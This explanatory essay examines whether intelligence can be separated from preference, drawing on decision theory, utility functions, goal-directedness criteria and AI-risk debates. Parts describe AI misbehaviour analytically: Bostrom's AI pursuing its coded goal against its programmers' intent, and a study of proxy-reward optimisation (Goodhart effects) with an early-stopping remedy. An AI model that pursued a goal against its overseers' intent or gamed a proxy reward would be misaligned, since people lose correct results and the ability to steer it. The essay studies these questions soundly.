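# Can intelligence be separated from preference?

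## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

People who are good at getting results usually also care which results they get, and everyday speech hardly separates intelligence from preference. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, describes an agent's aims with a utility function, which assigns numbers to possible outcomes. AI researchers use the same device to describe machines. If a machine reliably steers towards outcomes with high numbers, does it prefer those outcomes as a person would, or do the numbers merely describe where it steers?

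People who answer "merely a direction" have no standard text to cite. They tend to argue by analogy, and one of the more vivid examples involves a rocket and a car.

### The rocket car

In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak discussed the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that pursues making paperclips so single-mindedly that it leaves no room in the galaxy for human beings. Barak liked the thought experiment but found the scenario unlikely. He wrote of the machine's "fanaticism" and doubted that highly intelligent entities would "monomaniacally" pursue any particular goal.

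On LessWrong, a web forum where people have long argued about AI risk, a commenter on Barak's essay objected to both words. The commenter wrote that applying them to the paperclip maximiser commits the pathetic fallacy, the mistake of attributing human feeling to things that have none. The comparison was with an urban legend in which someone fixed a JATO, a small solid-fuel rocket that helps heavy aeroplanes take off, to a car and lit it. The car hit a cliff so fast that very little remained of the driver. The rocket had no off switch, so it burned until its fuel ran out. It was not fanatical about moving forward, and it was neither trying to kill anyone in its path nor trying to spare them. On this view, an AI is similarly just its code. If the code maximises some measure of utility, the machine will do so by every means it has, without zeal or resolve, and that is what makes it dangerous.

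Another participant replied that code which maximises a quantity without constraints did not seem very intelligent, and would be about as useful as a gun without a safety. The rocket commenter thought the word "intelligent" hardly mattered, since Stockfish, a chess program, beats every human player whether or not anyone calls it that, and preferred to ask what a system does and how. *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar point using the example of a submarine. A critic can prove from the schematics that nothing in the engine or the reactor swims, but the submarine can still destroy the critic with a nuclear weapon.

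Neither comparison establishes a conclusion about preference. The submarine comparison leaves open whether anything swims, since its point is only that the danger does not depend on the answer. The rocket comparison does deny an inner attitude, but a rocket is an easy case because it has no target and would hit a wall placed in front of it. A paperclip maximiser would go round the wall, and behaviour like that is much of the reason people say a dog wants its dinner. The remark that an AI is its code is also not enough on its own to rule out preference. Someone could equally say that everything a woman does is the operation of her neurons, and few would conclude that she prefers nothing.

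A utility function describes the outcomes a system pushes towards, but it does not by itself show that the system holds anything to be better than anything else. This modest claim rejects only an inference, so it allows that machines could have preferences. The rocket commenter goes further and says that the paperclip maximiser has no such attitude. Supporting that stronger claim requires an account of what a preference is and why the machine lacks one.

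### The vocabulary

Suppose that a computer controls a paperclip factory.

An outcome is a way things may turn out, such as the day ending with 100 paperclips in the crate. A policy is a rule that specifies what the controller does in each situation it may meet, and it need not mention any outcome. For example, a policy might have the controller order wire when the supply runs low and stop the belt when a press jams.

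A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the option with the higher expected number is the one chosen or preferred. The difference between choosing and preferring matters a great deal here. An observer can record a choice, but a preference in the human sense is an attitude of ranking one thing above another. It involves more than a tendency to bring the thing about, though philosophers disagree about what more. "Stance" here means a system's own evaluation or endorsement of what it is moving towards, if it has one.

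Outcomes are rarely certain, so choices are guided by expected utility, which is the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose each paperclip counts for one point of utility. The old press makes 100 clips nine days in ten and otherwise breaks down and makes none. The new press is equally likely to make 160 or 40.

Old press: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90  
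New press: 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 40 = 100

An expected utility maximiser always takes the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility, so it chooses to run the new press. A clerk with no interest in paperclips could do the same calculation and reach the same answer.

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that keeps tending towards an outcome when circumstances change or obstacles appear. If the wire supplier closes and the controller finds another, its behaviour is goal-directed. The behaviour of a press that stamps out clips for as long as someone feeds it wire is not, because the press does nothing to make up for a missing supplier. The factory also produces heat, however well it is run, but the heat is a side effect, because the factory would go on making clips if a new motor ran cooler.

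A terminal goal is something a system pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. The controller seeks wire only to make clips. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls this kind of goal a "final goal" and imagines an AI whose final goal is to make people happy, but which pursues it in a way its programmers never meant. The AI may understand perfectly well that they meant something else, but its goal is the one the code represents, and their intention is just another fact it knows. *Varieties of Doom*, a LessWrong essay, disputes this passage on the grounds that AIs will probably understand what people mean by their goals before becoming superintelligent. That may well be right, and it affects how much use programmers can make of that understanding, but knowing what someone meant is still different from pursuing it.

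### Three claims about intelligence and goals

Arguments about the paperclip maximiser tend to run together three claims:

- Intelligence can serve any goal.
- A system can pursue a goal without preferring it.
- A system can be intelligent and have no goal at all.

The orthogonality thesis, as AI theorists call it, is roughly the claim that intelligence can serve any goal. The stock example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI that is superb at planning and engineering but uses those skills only to make paperclips. One commenter on Barak's essay offered a working definition of intelligence as mainly the ability to steer towards a large set of possible futures. The agent's values, goals or utility function determine which of those futures it heads for, and more intelligence enlarges the set. This definition assumes that ability and goals are separate, so it can hardly count as evidence that they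 are separate in real minds. Barak suspected that they are not, at least at the extremes. People have learned to diversify their investments and take precautions against the unknown, and he expected a very intelligent AI to learn the same and not stake everything on one goal.

Even if Barak is wrong and a paperclip maximiser is possible, that wouldn't settle whether it prefers paperclips. Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis can consistently hold that it does.

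Most people would find the chess engine Stockfish a natural example of pursuit without preference. It heads for checkmate against any defence, and when the opponent blocks one route it looks for another. The usual view is that it does not hold checkmate to be better than defeat, but watching its games cannot settle this, since its moves are what one would expect from a player who badly wanted to win. Someone who thinks that preference is just reliable pursuit will say that Stockfish prefers checkmate in the only sense there is. The dispute is about what, if anything, a preference requires beyond reliable pursuit.

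A LessWrong commenter made the related point that any sufficiently powerful optimiser will probably contain some part that understands wise concepts, because wisdom is useful for many kinds of goals, but that this does not make the whole system wise. The commenter suspected that a process could be powerful enough to rearrange matter on a cosmic scale while its "driver" was neither wise nor even conscious. The comment concerns wisdom and consciousness more than preference, but it shows why we cannot infer a system's stance from the ideas it can handle. For example, a program that models human grief to predict what people will buy may have no attitude toward grief beyond using the concept for prediction.

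The claim that a system can be intelligent with no goal at all needs a different kind of example, a system that pursues nothing. A language model that has not yet been trained to act as an assistant is a fair candidate. Barak's essay reports the blogger Scott Alexander's view that the words "agent", "genie" and "oracle" fit such models badly and that "simulator" fits them better, because the model continues a text in whatever voice suits the text and has no personality of its own. Barak also argues more generally that the fact that intelligence and agency evolved together in humans does not mean they must go together in machines. He has no doubt that someone will eventually build an AI with goals of its own, one that people could think of as an individual creature, but he doubts that this description will fit every strong AI, or even most.

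One reply accepted that intelligence can be separated from preference but predicted that it will not be, because developers have strong incentives to train and deploy systems that act. That is a forecast about industry, and it does not count against the possibility of separating them. A participant in the same thread also remarked that one can define intelligence so that it presumes agency. For example, if intelligence is the ability to steer, a pure predictor seems a poor example of it. Such a definition would rule out intelligence without goals, but it would not be evidence about what predictors can do.

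Intelligence could therefore exist without preference in two ways. A machine might steer strongly towards an outcome it does not prefer, or it might be very capable but steer towards nothing. The difference matters for safety. A machine that pursues paperclips without caring about them is as dangerous to bystanders as one that cares, which is what the rocket story gets right. By contrast, a machine without goals pursues nothing until somebody gives it a goal.

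### Three uses of "utility function"

The phrase "utility function" also causes trouble, because it has at least three uses. *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a forum post, observes that people argue for or against utility functions without saying what they mean by them, and it distinguishes four hypotheses. Two concern machines: that the first artificial general intelligence will behave as if it maximised some utility function, and that superintelligent systems will do so more and more. Two concern people: that utility functions are a useful model of human preferences, and that a given person's values would converge on some utility function if she had enough time and resources to reflect. The rocket commenter, who spoke of code that maximises its measure of utility, had in mind a utility function that is a working part of the system, which is not part of any of the four hypotheses.

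A program's goal can be a component that a programmer wrote into it. A paperclip factory's controller, for example, may contain a line that awards one point per paperclip. Anyone with access can find that line and change it to staples, and the factory will then make staples. A score that developers use during training, however, need not remain as part of the finished program. Barak gives figures for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020 whose training rewarded predicting the next piece of text. By his estimate, the version with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) gave the correct next piece a probability of about 14%, and the version with 175 billion gave it about 17.7%. Accuracy on three-digit subtraction rose from 9.2% in the smaller version to 94.2% in the larger. The training score gave little indication of what the larger program could do, so it would be rash to treat that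 score as a description of the program's goal.

The phrase can also summarise behaviour without implying anything about the machinery behind it. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* notes that seemingly anything can count as a utility maximiser in this sense, because we can assign a high number to whatever it does and a low number to everything else. But only some systems are goal-directed. A commenter tried to rescue the idea by requiring the function to be "reasonable", but could not find a requirement that worked. Requiring the function to be simple excludes human values, which are complicated. Requiring it to concern only states of the world excludes people who would prevent suffering in the past if they could. Requiring it to be comprehensible to a human might exclude an AI that had extrapolated the values of an octopus.

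Even where the summary is good, the agent's internals may look quite different. Another commenter pointed out that the theorems supporting expected utility show only that an agent must act *as if* it first worked out probabilities and then took the best option. The agent need not have separate parts for these two steps. The commenter's example was the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

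Third, a utility function can state what someone values. Economists use it this way as a simplification. A statement of what someone values can conflict with a summary of their behaviour. One participant in the discussion of *What are we assuming about utility functions?* loves their children and likes chocolate. At any given moment they are much more likely to want the children out of the way than to turn down chocolate, so a summary of their momentary choices might well favour the chocolate. They would want an AI to respect their greater but less steady preference for the children, but admitted they did not know how to write that preference down in a form that would generalise.

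An argument can shift unnoticed from one use of a term to another. For example, someone might see that a machine behaves as if it maximised paperclips, infer that it has a paperclip function inside it, and then conclude that it values paperclips. The first inference needs evidence about the machine's internal workings. The second needs an account of what valuing is, because neither behaviour nor code can show that a machine values something until someone has said what would count as valuing.

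The same numbers can have very different uses. In an example that a commenter in the same discussion traces to research on machines that learn what people want, an AI should help a person make coffee but should not start drinking coffee itself. Suppose the designers write down how much the person values having coffee on the table in the morning and put those numbers into the machine. The numbers describe what she values, but in the machine they are also a component that directs its actions, such as going to the kitchen, moving around a chair and getting the tin from the cupboard. We can't tell from the numbers whether the machine also prefers that she have her coffee, because they would be the same either way.

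## What a utility function states and what it leaves out

Most modern uses of utility functions rest on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. The theorem starts from a person's preferences and derives a number for each outcome. It supports a weaker reading of these numbers than the natural one, which is that they measure how much the person wants each outcome.

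### From preferences to numbers

Suppose Ana can spend a week at home, on the coast or in the mountains. She likes home least and the mountains most. She may also face lotteries, meaning options that lead to outcomes with known probabilities, such as a ticket with a 30% chance of the mountains and otherwise a week at home. The theorem assumes four things, its axioms, about how she ranks such options:

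- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, she ranks L at least as high as N.
- Continuity: if she ranks L above M and M above N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to her as M.
- Independence: she prefers L to M if and only if she prefers a mixture of L with a third lottery to the same mixture of M with that lottery.

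If Ana's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The proof builds this function by first assigning 0 to home and 1 to the mountains. By continuity, Ana finds some lottery between the mountains and home exactly as good as the coast for certain. If that lottery gives her a one in four chance of the mountains, the coast gets 0.25. Multiplying everything by 4 to remove the fraction gives home 0, the coast 1 and the mountains 4.

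The function now predicts choices Ana has not yet made. If she must choose between a 50% chance of the coast and a 20% chance of the mountains, with home as the outcome otherwise, she takes the second. The coast is worth a 25% chance of the mountains to her, so by independence the first option is worth only a 12.5% chance of the mountains. The expected utilities, 0.5 for the first option and 0.8 for the second, give the same ranking.

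Some preferences fail the axioms. Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom?* that every utility function defines a set of preferences, but some sets of preferences can't be represented by one. Their example is lexicographic preferences, which work like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A man who always takes the option with the lower chance of death, and considers money only to break ties, has preferences of this kind. They violate continuity because he would rather stay alive without a prize than take any gamble for it that carries a risk of death, however large the prize.

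The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern treated them as objective chances, though one can also treat them as degrees of belief. One participant in the discussion of *What are we assuming about utility functions?* thought that taking probabilities as given was a serious limitation, since real agents have to work them out for themselves. Another replied that a few well-understood chances, such as coin flips, are enough to measure an agent's other probabilities. For example, if Ana is indifferent between a 60% chance of the mountains and getting the mountains only if it rains tomorrow, with home otherwise in both cases, she is treating rain as 60% likely.

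Mathematically, the theorem can partly be run backwards, from the numbers to a preference. Any ranking of lotteries by the expected value of some function satisfies the four axioms. But this yields only an ordering of options, which might record Ana's preferences or just the output of a booking program. Von Neumann and Morgenstern were open about how little they had assumed, writing that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose expected value it is legitimate to calculate.

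### Why the numbers amount to a direction

Ana's utilities could just as well be 7, 10 and 19, which come from multiplying 0, 1 and 4 by 3 and adding 7. Tripling every utility triples the expected utility of every lottery, and adding 7 to every utility raises it by 7, so neither step changes how the lotteries rank. The theorem therefore fixes the function only up to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. A negative multiplier would reverse the ranking.

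What both versions share is that the coast lies a quarter of the way from home to the mountains. One can remove the arbitrary part by subtracting the mean from each set of numbers and then dividing by the length, the square root of the sum of the squares:

(0, 1, 4) − 5/3 = (−1.67, −0.67, 2.33); divided by 2.94, this is about (−0.57, −0.23, 0.79)  
(7, 10, 19) − 12 = (−5, −2, 7); divided by 8.83, this is about (−0.57, −0.23, 0.79)

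The result is an arrow of length one. Each lottery over the three outcomes can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with the three certain outcomes at the corners. The arrow lies in the plane of the triangle and points the way expected utility rises fastest. Lines at right angles to it join lotteries that Ana finds equally good. Two utility functions rank all the lotteries the same way if and only if they give the same arrow, and in this exact sense a utility function is a direction. The one exception is a function that gives every outcome the same number, which has no arrow because every lottery then has the same expected utility.

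Subtracting 10 from each utility in Ana's first set gives −10, −9 and −6 and leaves the arrow unchanged, so the function doesn't show whether the best outcome is good or only the least bad. Suppose Ben faces one of three prison sentences, and he finds the middle one exactly as bad as a gamble with a one-in-four chance of the shortest and a three-in-four chance of the longest. His utilities for the longest, middle and shortest sentences can be 0, 1 and 4, the same as Ana's, even though she is looking forward to her week and he dreads all three sentences.

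The size of the numbers is also uninformative. A factory controller that awards a million points per paperclip makes the same choices as one that awards a single point, so large utilities are not evidence of the "fanaticism" that Barak attributed to the paperclip maximiser. Similarly, if Ben's best outcome has a utility of 40 and Ana's has a utility of 4, it doesn't follow that Ben wants his ten times as much as Ana wants hers, or even that he wants it more. Anyone who wants to add two people's utilities must first choose a common scale, because the theorem does not supply one.

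### Does utility measure strength of desire?

Some economists have wanted utility to measure more than this. *Expected utility* (2002), a piece on the economist John Quiggin's website, describes part of the dispute. Leonard Savage warned against confusing von Neumann and Morgenstern's function with the older notion of utility in situations without risk. Kenneth Arrow went further and called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". Utility is cardinal if the differences between the numbers mean something, and not only their order. Maurice Allais, the most prominent critic of expected utility theory, disagreed. He thought that satisfaction has a real intensity, which exists before anyone offers a gamble, and that a person's attitude to risk is separate.

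Ana's willingness to swap the coast for a one-in-four chance of the mountains illustrates the disagreement. Compared with staying at home, she might enjoy the coast only a quarter as much as the mountains, or she might enjoy it half as much but also like taking a chance. The theorem assigns the coast 0.25 either way. On Allais's view, this number leaves out a difference between two states of mind, while someone who agrees with Arrow would deny that the difference exists.

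Common sense supports Allais in the case of people. Someone who has never gambled can surely want one thing much more than another, and most people can tell looking forward to something from dreading it less than the alternatives. But the evidence for this has to come from something other than choices between lotteries, such as what Ana reports or how she reacts to the news. Even if desires have strengths, a utility function derived from choices under risk doesn't reliably measure them. It is also uncertain whether a machine has any such strengths to measure.

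### The geometry of reward

The same picture applies to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy to collect more. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) develops this picture for settings with a finite number of states and actions.

Consider a robot that moves between a kitchen and a hall and can either stay where it is or leave. Any policy leads it to do each of four things with a certain frequency: stay in the kitchen, leave the kitchen, stay in the hall or leave the hall. These frequencies, with later moments counting for less, make up what Karwowski and colleagues call the policy's occupancy measure. Multiply each frequency by the reward for that action in that room, add up the results, and the total is the policy's expected return, the quantity that training tries to increase.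 In symbols, if η is the list of frequencies and R the list of rewards:

expected return = η · R

The robot can't choose the four frequencies independently, because leaving the kitchen puts it in the hall. The possible lists of frequencies form a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners correspond to policies that never choose at random. With S states and A actions, the polytope has S × (A − 1) dimensions, so with the robot's two states and two actions it has two. It serves the same purpose as the triangle of lotteries in Ana's example.

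Only the part of the reward that lies along this shape can affect which policy does better. Karwowski and colleagues project each reward function onto it and measure the angle between the resulting arrows. They prove that the angle is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Projection serves the same purpose as subtracting the mean did for Ana, but it removes more. It removes a fixed bonus at every step, and also a bonus that the robot gains on entering the hall and loses on leaving, suitably adjusted for the lower weight of later rewards.

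The angle matters because designers often train a system on a proxy, a reward that only approximates what they want. Goodhart's law, in its popular form, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The geometry explains why. We can picture training as a path that starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true return also rises at first. Eventually the path hits a face of the polytope and must turn to follow it, and the new direction may lower the true return. This can happen only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to that face, so it is less likely when the proxy is closer to the true reward.

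Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They made proxies by blending the true reward with another one in varying proportions, then optimised the proxies harder and harder. The true return rose and later fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They also derived a rule for stopping early, which requires an upper limit on the angle. The rule prevented the fall in every case, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment.

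These were toy worlds, so 19.3% is not an estimate of how often large systems go wrong. But the explanation is relevant to whether intelligence can be separated from preference, because it accounts for a system that works hard at the wrong thing without assuming that the system values its reward. It uses only an angle and the shape of what is possible.

### A utility function for any policy

Ana's utility function committed her to choices she had not yet made because there were only three outcomes, and none of them depended on how she reached it. But an outcome can also be defined as a whole history, a record of everything that happened and everything the agent did. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah uses such histories to make precise the point that anything can count as a utility maximiser. He assigns a history a utility of 1 if every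 action in it is the one the agent's policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. Following the policy then guarantees a utility of 1, the highest possible.

Shah's example is a robot that always twitches. Suppose it runs for three seconds and can either twitch or rest in each, which gives eight possible histories. If the history with three twitches has utility 1 and the other seven have utility 0, the robot is a perfect expected utility maximiser. Subtracting the mean and scaling the length to one also gives this utility function a direction, with values of about 0.94 for three twitches and −0.13 for each of the other histories.

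Hardly anyone would conclude that the robot is trying to twitch, since a loose wire could produce the same behaviour. Nothing in the robot needs to represent the function either, because an observer can write it down afterwards by copying out the policy. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that a function can be fitted to any history of behaviour in this way. Such a function predicts nothing, because the observer must already know what the robot will do in every situation to write down Shah's function. By contrast, a function that awards one point per paperclip is short, and it implies that the controller will look for more wire when its supplier closes.

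Shah's recipe fails if an outcome can only be the final state of the world. If an outcome is just the final position of the robot's arm, for example, then twitching and resting lead to the same outcome whenever the arm ends up where it started, so they must have the same utility. But this restriction, which the earlier attempt to define a "reasonable" function also relied on, excludes preferences that people have, such as wanting a race to be run fairly whoever wins.

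So an observer who learns only that a system maximises some utility function has learned nothing about what it does, let alone what it prefers. People disagree about what this means for advanced AI. In the forum reply *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, the commenter accepts the argument as technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection. Grace (2021) argues against Shah's conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

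### The same behaviour with the opposite reward

The theorem started from Ana's preferences, so it ruled out a negative multiplier, which would have reversed them. An observer who starts from behaviour has a harder task, because they don't know the preferences in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how a machine might work out what people want by watching what they do. They split the explanation of a policy into a reward function and a planner, which is the process, sensible or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as possible by supposing that the observer knows it perfectly.

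Imagine a man who always takes chocolate when someone offers him chocolate or fruit. Several pairs of planner and reward fit him equally well:

- a rational planner, with a reward R that favours chocolate;
- an anti-rational planner, which always picks whatever scores worst, with the reward −R;
- an indifferent planner, which picks chocolate whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero for everything.

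The chocolate example generalises to any policy. We can define a reward of 1 for the action the policy takes and 0 for every other action, much as Shah did for whole histories. A planner that picks the action with the largest immediate reward will then reproduce the policy. If we flip the sign of the reward and have the planner pick the smallest reward instead, the behaviour is the same. More observation cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the observer already knows what the man would do in every situation.

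Korinek and Balwit describe a "dualism" between goals and actions, in which one can work out actions from goals and goals from actions. That works if the agent chooses what is best by its own goals. Without that assumption, the step from actions to goals fails, and even the sign of the reward is open. (Korinek and Balwit themselves warn that simple models of this kind leave out the competing goals that people have.)

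Occam's razor, the advice to choose the simplest explanation that fits, hardly helps to distinguish a plausible account of what someone wants from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. By that measure the two accounts are almost equally simple, because the anti-rational version needs little more than two extra minus signs.

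Occam's razor may favour the silly explanations. Any explanation of a policy must contain enough information to produce it, so none can be much shorter than the policy's shortest description. The indifferent planner with zero reward is barely longer than that description, because it adds only the zero reward to the policy. The greedy planner with a reward for doing what the policy does is nearly as short.

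A realistic account of a person is probably much longer, because it has to separate what they want from the mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to state how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

They offer this last step as a conjecture and support it with mostly qualitative arguments. The formal results also depend on the choice of programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. This doesn't help much, because the inventor would already have to know the sensible explanation. Occam's razor also fails if it counts a program's running time as well as its length.

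Deciding the matter would take what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, assuming that people usually get what they want when it is easy to get would rule out the man who hates chocolate and always eats it. Researchers often assume that people choose well apart from random errors, but this is too strong, because many human errors are systematic. People evidently share some normative assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, people cannot have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

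The process behind the behaviour is another source of evidence. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win a lot of money, and think, based on his confidence, that she will lose. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, yet a rational Alice would call with either.

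If Alice were a program, we could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half. The other would estimate the chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. The code could show which version she was, but only if, as Armstrong and Mindermann add, the variables mean what their names suggest. Someone would have to establish that the variable labelled "chance of winning" tracks her chance of winning. This is harder with a human Alice, since nobody has labelled the parts of her brain.

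## How goal-directed behaviour differs from mere motion

Even if a utility function gives only a direction, the system it describes can differ from a body with momentum by finding another way to its goal when one is blocked. A moving body keeps its momentum until a force changes it, and then continues along its new path. The rocket car fits this description well. Alex Flint gives a similar example in *The ground of optimization* (2020), where he points out that a satellite pushed slightly off course has no tendency to return to its old orbit. The factory controller, however, found another wire supplier when its first one closed, which a body with only momentum could not do.

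### Romeo and the iron filings

The American psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), compared Romeo with iron filings near a magnet. If nothing is in the way, Romeo moves towards Juliet as directly as the filings move towards the magnet. If someone puts a card in front of the magnet, the filings stay pressed against it. If someone builds a wall between the lovers, Romeo climbs it or finds a way round. James wrote that for the filings "the path is fixed" and whether they arrive depends on accidents, whereas for Romeo "it is the end which is fixed".

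"Direction" can be the right word for what a utility function gives, even if "momentum" is the wrong one. The arrow that summarised Ana's holiday preferences pointed towards better outcomes, regardless of which way she was moving. Similarly, Romeo may have to walk away from Juliet to fetch a ladder, so his momentum points away from her even though he is trying to reach her.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow explained how a machine could pursue a goal through negative feedback, which means using the gap between its present state and that goal to correct what it does. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heater on when the room is at 18 and off when the room is warm enough. If someone opens a window and the temperature falls, the heater comes on again. A homing torpedo turns when its target turns, whereas an ordinary shell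 cannot correct its course after it is fired.

The simplest kind of feedback would not get Romeo over the wall, though. If he only ever moved closer to Juliet, he would end up pressed against the bricks like the filings, because fetching the ladder first takes him further away from her. He has to anticipate what the ladder will let him do. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow allowed for this by treating predictive behaviour as a separate category, such as a cat running to where the mouse is about to be.

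### Six cases

Several later criteria are more exact, but they disagree about a few simple cases: a ball rolling into a valley, a bottle cap, a thermostat, a robot that shoots blue things, and two chess programs.

Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot that sweeps a camera across its surroundings and fires a laser wherever the picture is blue enough. If someone projects a blue hologram in front of it, it fires uselessly at the image and leaves the projector alone. If someone puts a colour-inverting lens over the camera, it shoots yellow things instead. This behaviour doesn't fit the goal an onlooker might otherwise attribute to the robot, which is to rid the world of blue.

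One chess program has a table with a good move for every position. (The table would be far too big to build, but one for noughts and crosses is easy.) A second program instead uses the rules to search through the possible continuations from the current position, and picks the move with the best result. In an ordinary game the two programs make the same moves.

### Returning to a target

*The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any of a large set of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly adjusts it to make (x² − 2)² smaller. With his settings, a guess of 1 becomes 1.004 after one step and eventually reaches 1.414. If someone overwrites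 the guess with 3 halfway through, the next step takes it to 2.916, and the program still arrives at 1.414. But a new guess of −1 is outside the basin, and the program then settles on the negative root.

The ball in the valley is an optimising system too, because it reaches the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even after a knock. Other examples are a room with a thermostat and a heater, and a board with either chess program playing a weaker opponent. A room with the blue-minimising robot also qualifies, within limits, because the robot will deal with any new blue object someone brings in. The bottle cap is not an optimising system, because it does not tend to go back on after someone unscrews it.

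Flint accepts grouping the ball with the chess programs, odd as that may seem, and treats the difference between them as one of degree. A barrier on the slope stops the ball, but a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over, so the system with the robot withstands more kinds of disturbance. James's wall is therefore a harder version of a test that the ball can pass in an easier form.

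Flint also measures how easily a small change can give a system a new target. Changing a few memory registers in a robot that moves a vase can send the vase somewhere else. No comparably small change will make the ball roll to another spot, because its target depends on the shape of the whole valley. A thermostat has a dial for changing its target, and changing one line of code in the paperclip controller would make the factory produce staples.

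Flint's definition covers the behaviour of a whole physical system, and it does not require any part of that system to represent the target, let alone favour it.

### Agent or device

The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained goals in terms of how observers predict behaviour. An observer can use physics, which Dennett called the physical stance. Another option is to treat the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and work out what such an agent would do, which he called the intentional stance. On his view, we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Someone playing against a chess program does much better by assuming that it will take an undefended queen than by trying to trace the electrons through the computer.

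Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues more or less efficiently. Their observer starts with equal confidence in the two kinds of description, watches what the system does, and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence:

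P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

One test of the method used a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to what was directly in front of it and to its own last move. An agent could have any one of the balloons as its goal. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured "agent" by about 940 to 1. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because so few routes led there. A triangle that ran in circles was classed as a device, and so was one that followed the walls, although an observer might say that it wanted to avoid them.

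The comparison depends on which descriptions the observer can use. One triangle headed for a balloon, then changed course and went to another. It counted as an agent only when Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals partway. Without that option, its route looked so inefficient that "device" was the better explanation. The triangle that ran in circles might also have fit the agent description better if running in circles had been on the list of goals.

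A falling stone is easier to predict from physics than from a wish to reach the ground, because the wish does not explain why the path is a parabola. Physics also predicts the ball and the bottle cap better than a goal does. Orseau and colleagues follow Dennett in treating the thermostat as borderline, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". The blue-minimising robot is also borderline until the hologram appears, after which "fire at whatever looks blue" predicts its behaviour better than "get rid of blue things".

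Both chess programs count as agents in ordinary play, including the one that only looks up moves. Orseau and colleagues make this point about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose policy network can choose good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. They mean that the short description is useful, which could be true even if the network wants nothing.

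### Acting otherwise if actions had other effects

A rock that is the right size to block a pipe stops water very well, but only by accident. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use this example to argue against definitions that consider only what a system actually does. By their definition, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. This includes a firm that sets a different price when it learns its customers have become more sensitive to price, but excludes the rock, which would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

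In their main example a mouse stands between two squares on slippery ice. It goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The chance of reaching the cheese is then:

Choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70  
Choosing left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

Suppose the ice changes, so that the mouse goes the way it chooses only a quarter of the time. The two figures swap, and the best way to go right is to choose left. On this definition, a mouse that learns this from repeated trials and changes its choice is an agent, while one that keeps choosing right out of habit is not, even though the two behaved identically before the ice changed.

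Shah makes a similar comparison in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, using two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One searches for moves using the rules, and the other looks them up in a table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the search program will still play perfectly, while the table program will keep making rows and lose. Only the search looks like an attempt to win, even though the two programs were indistinguishable in the original game.

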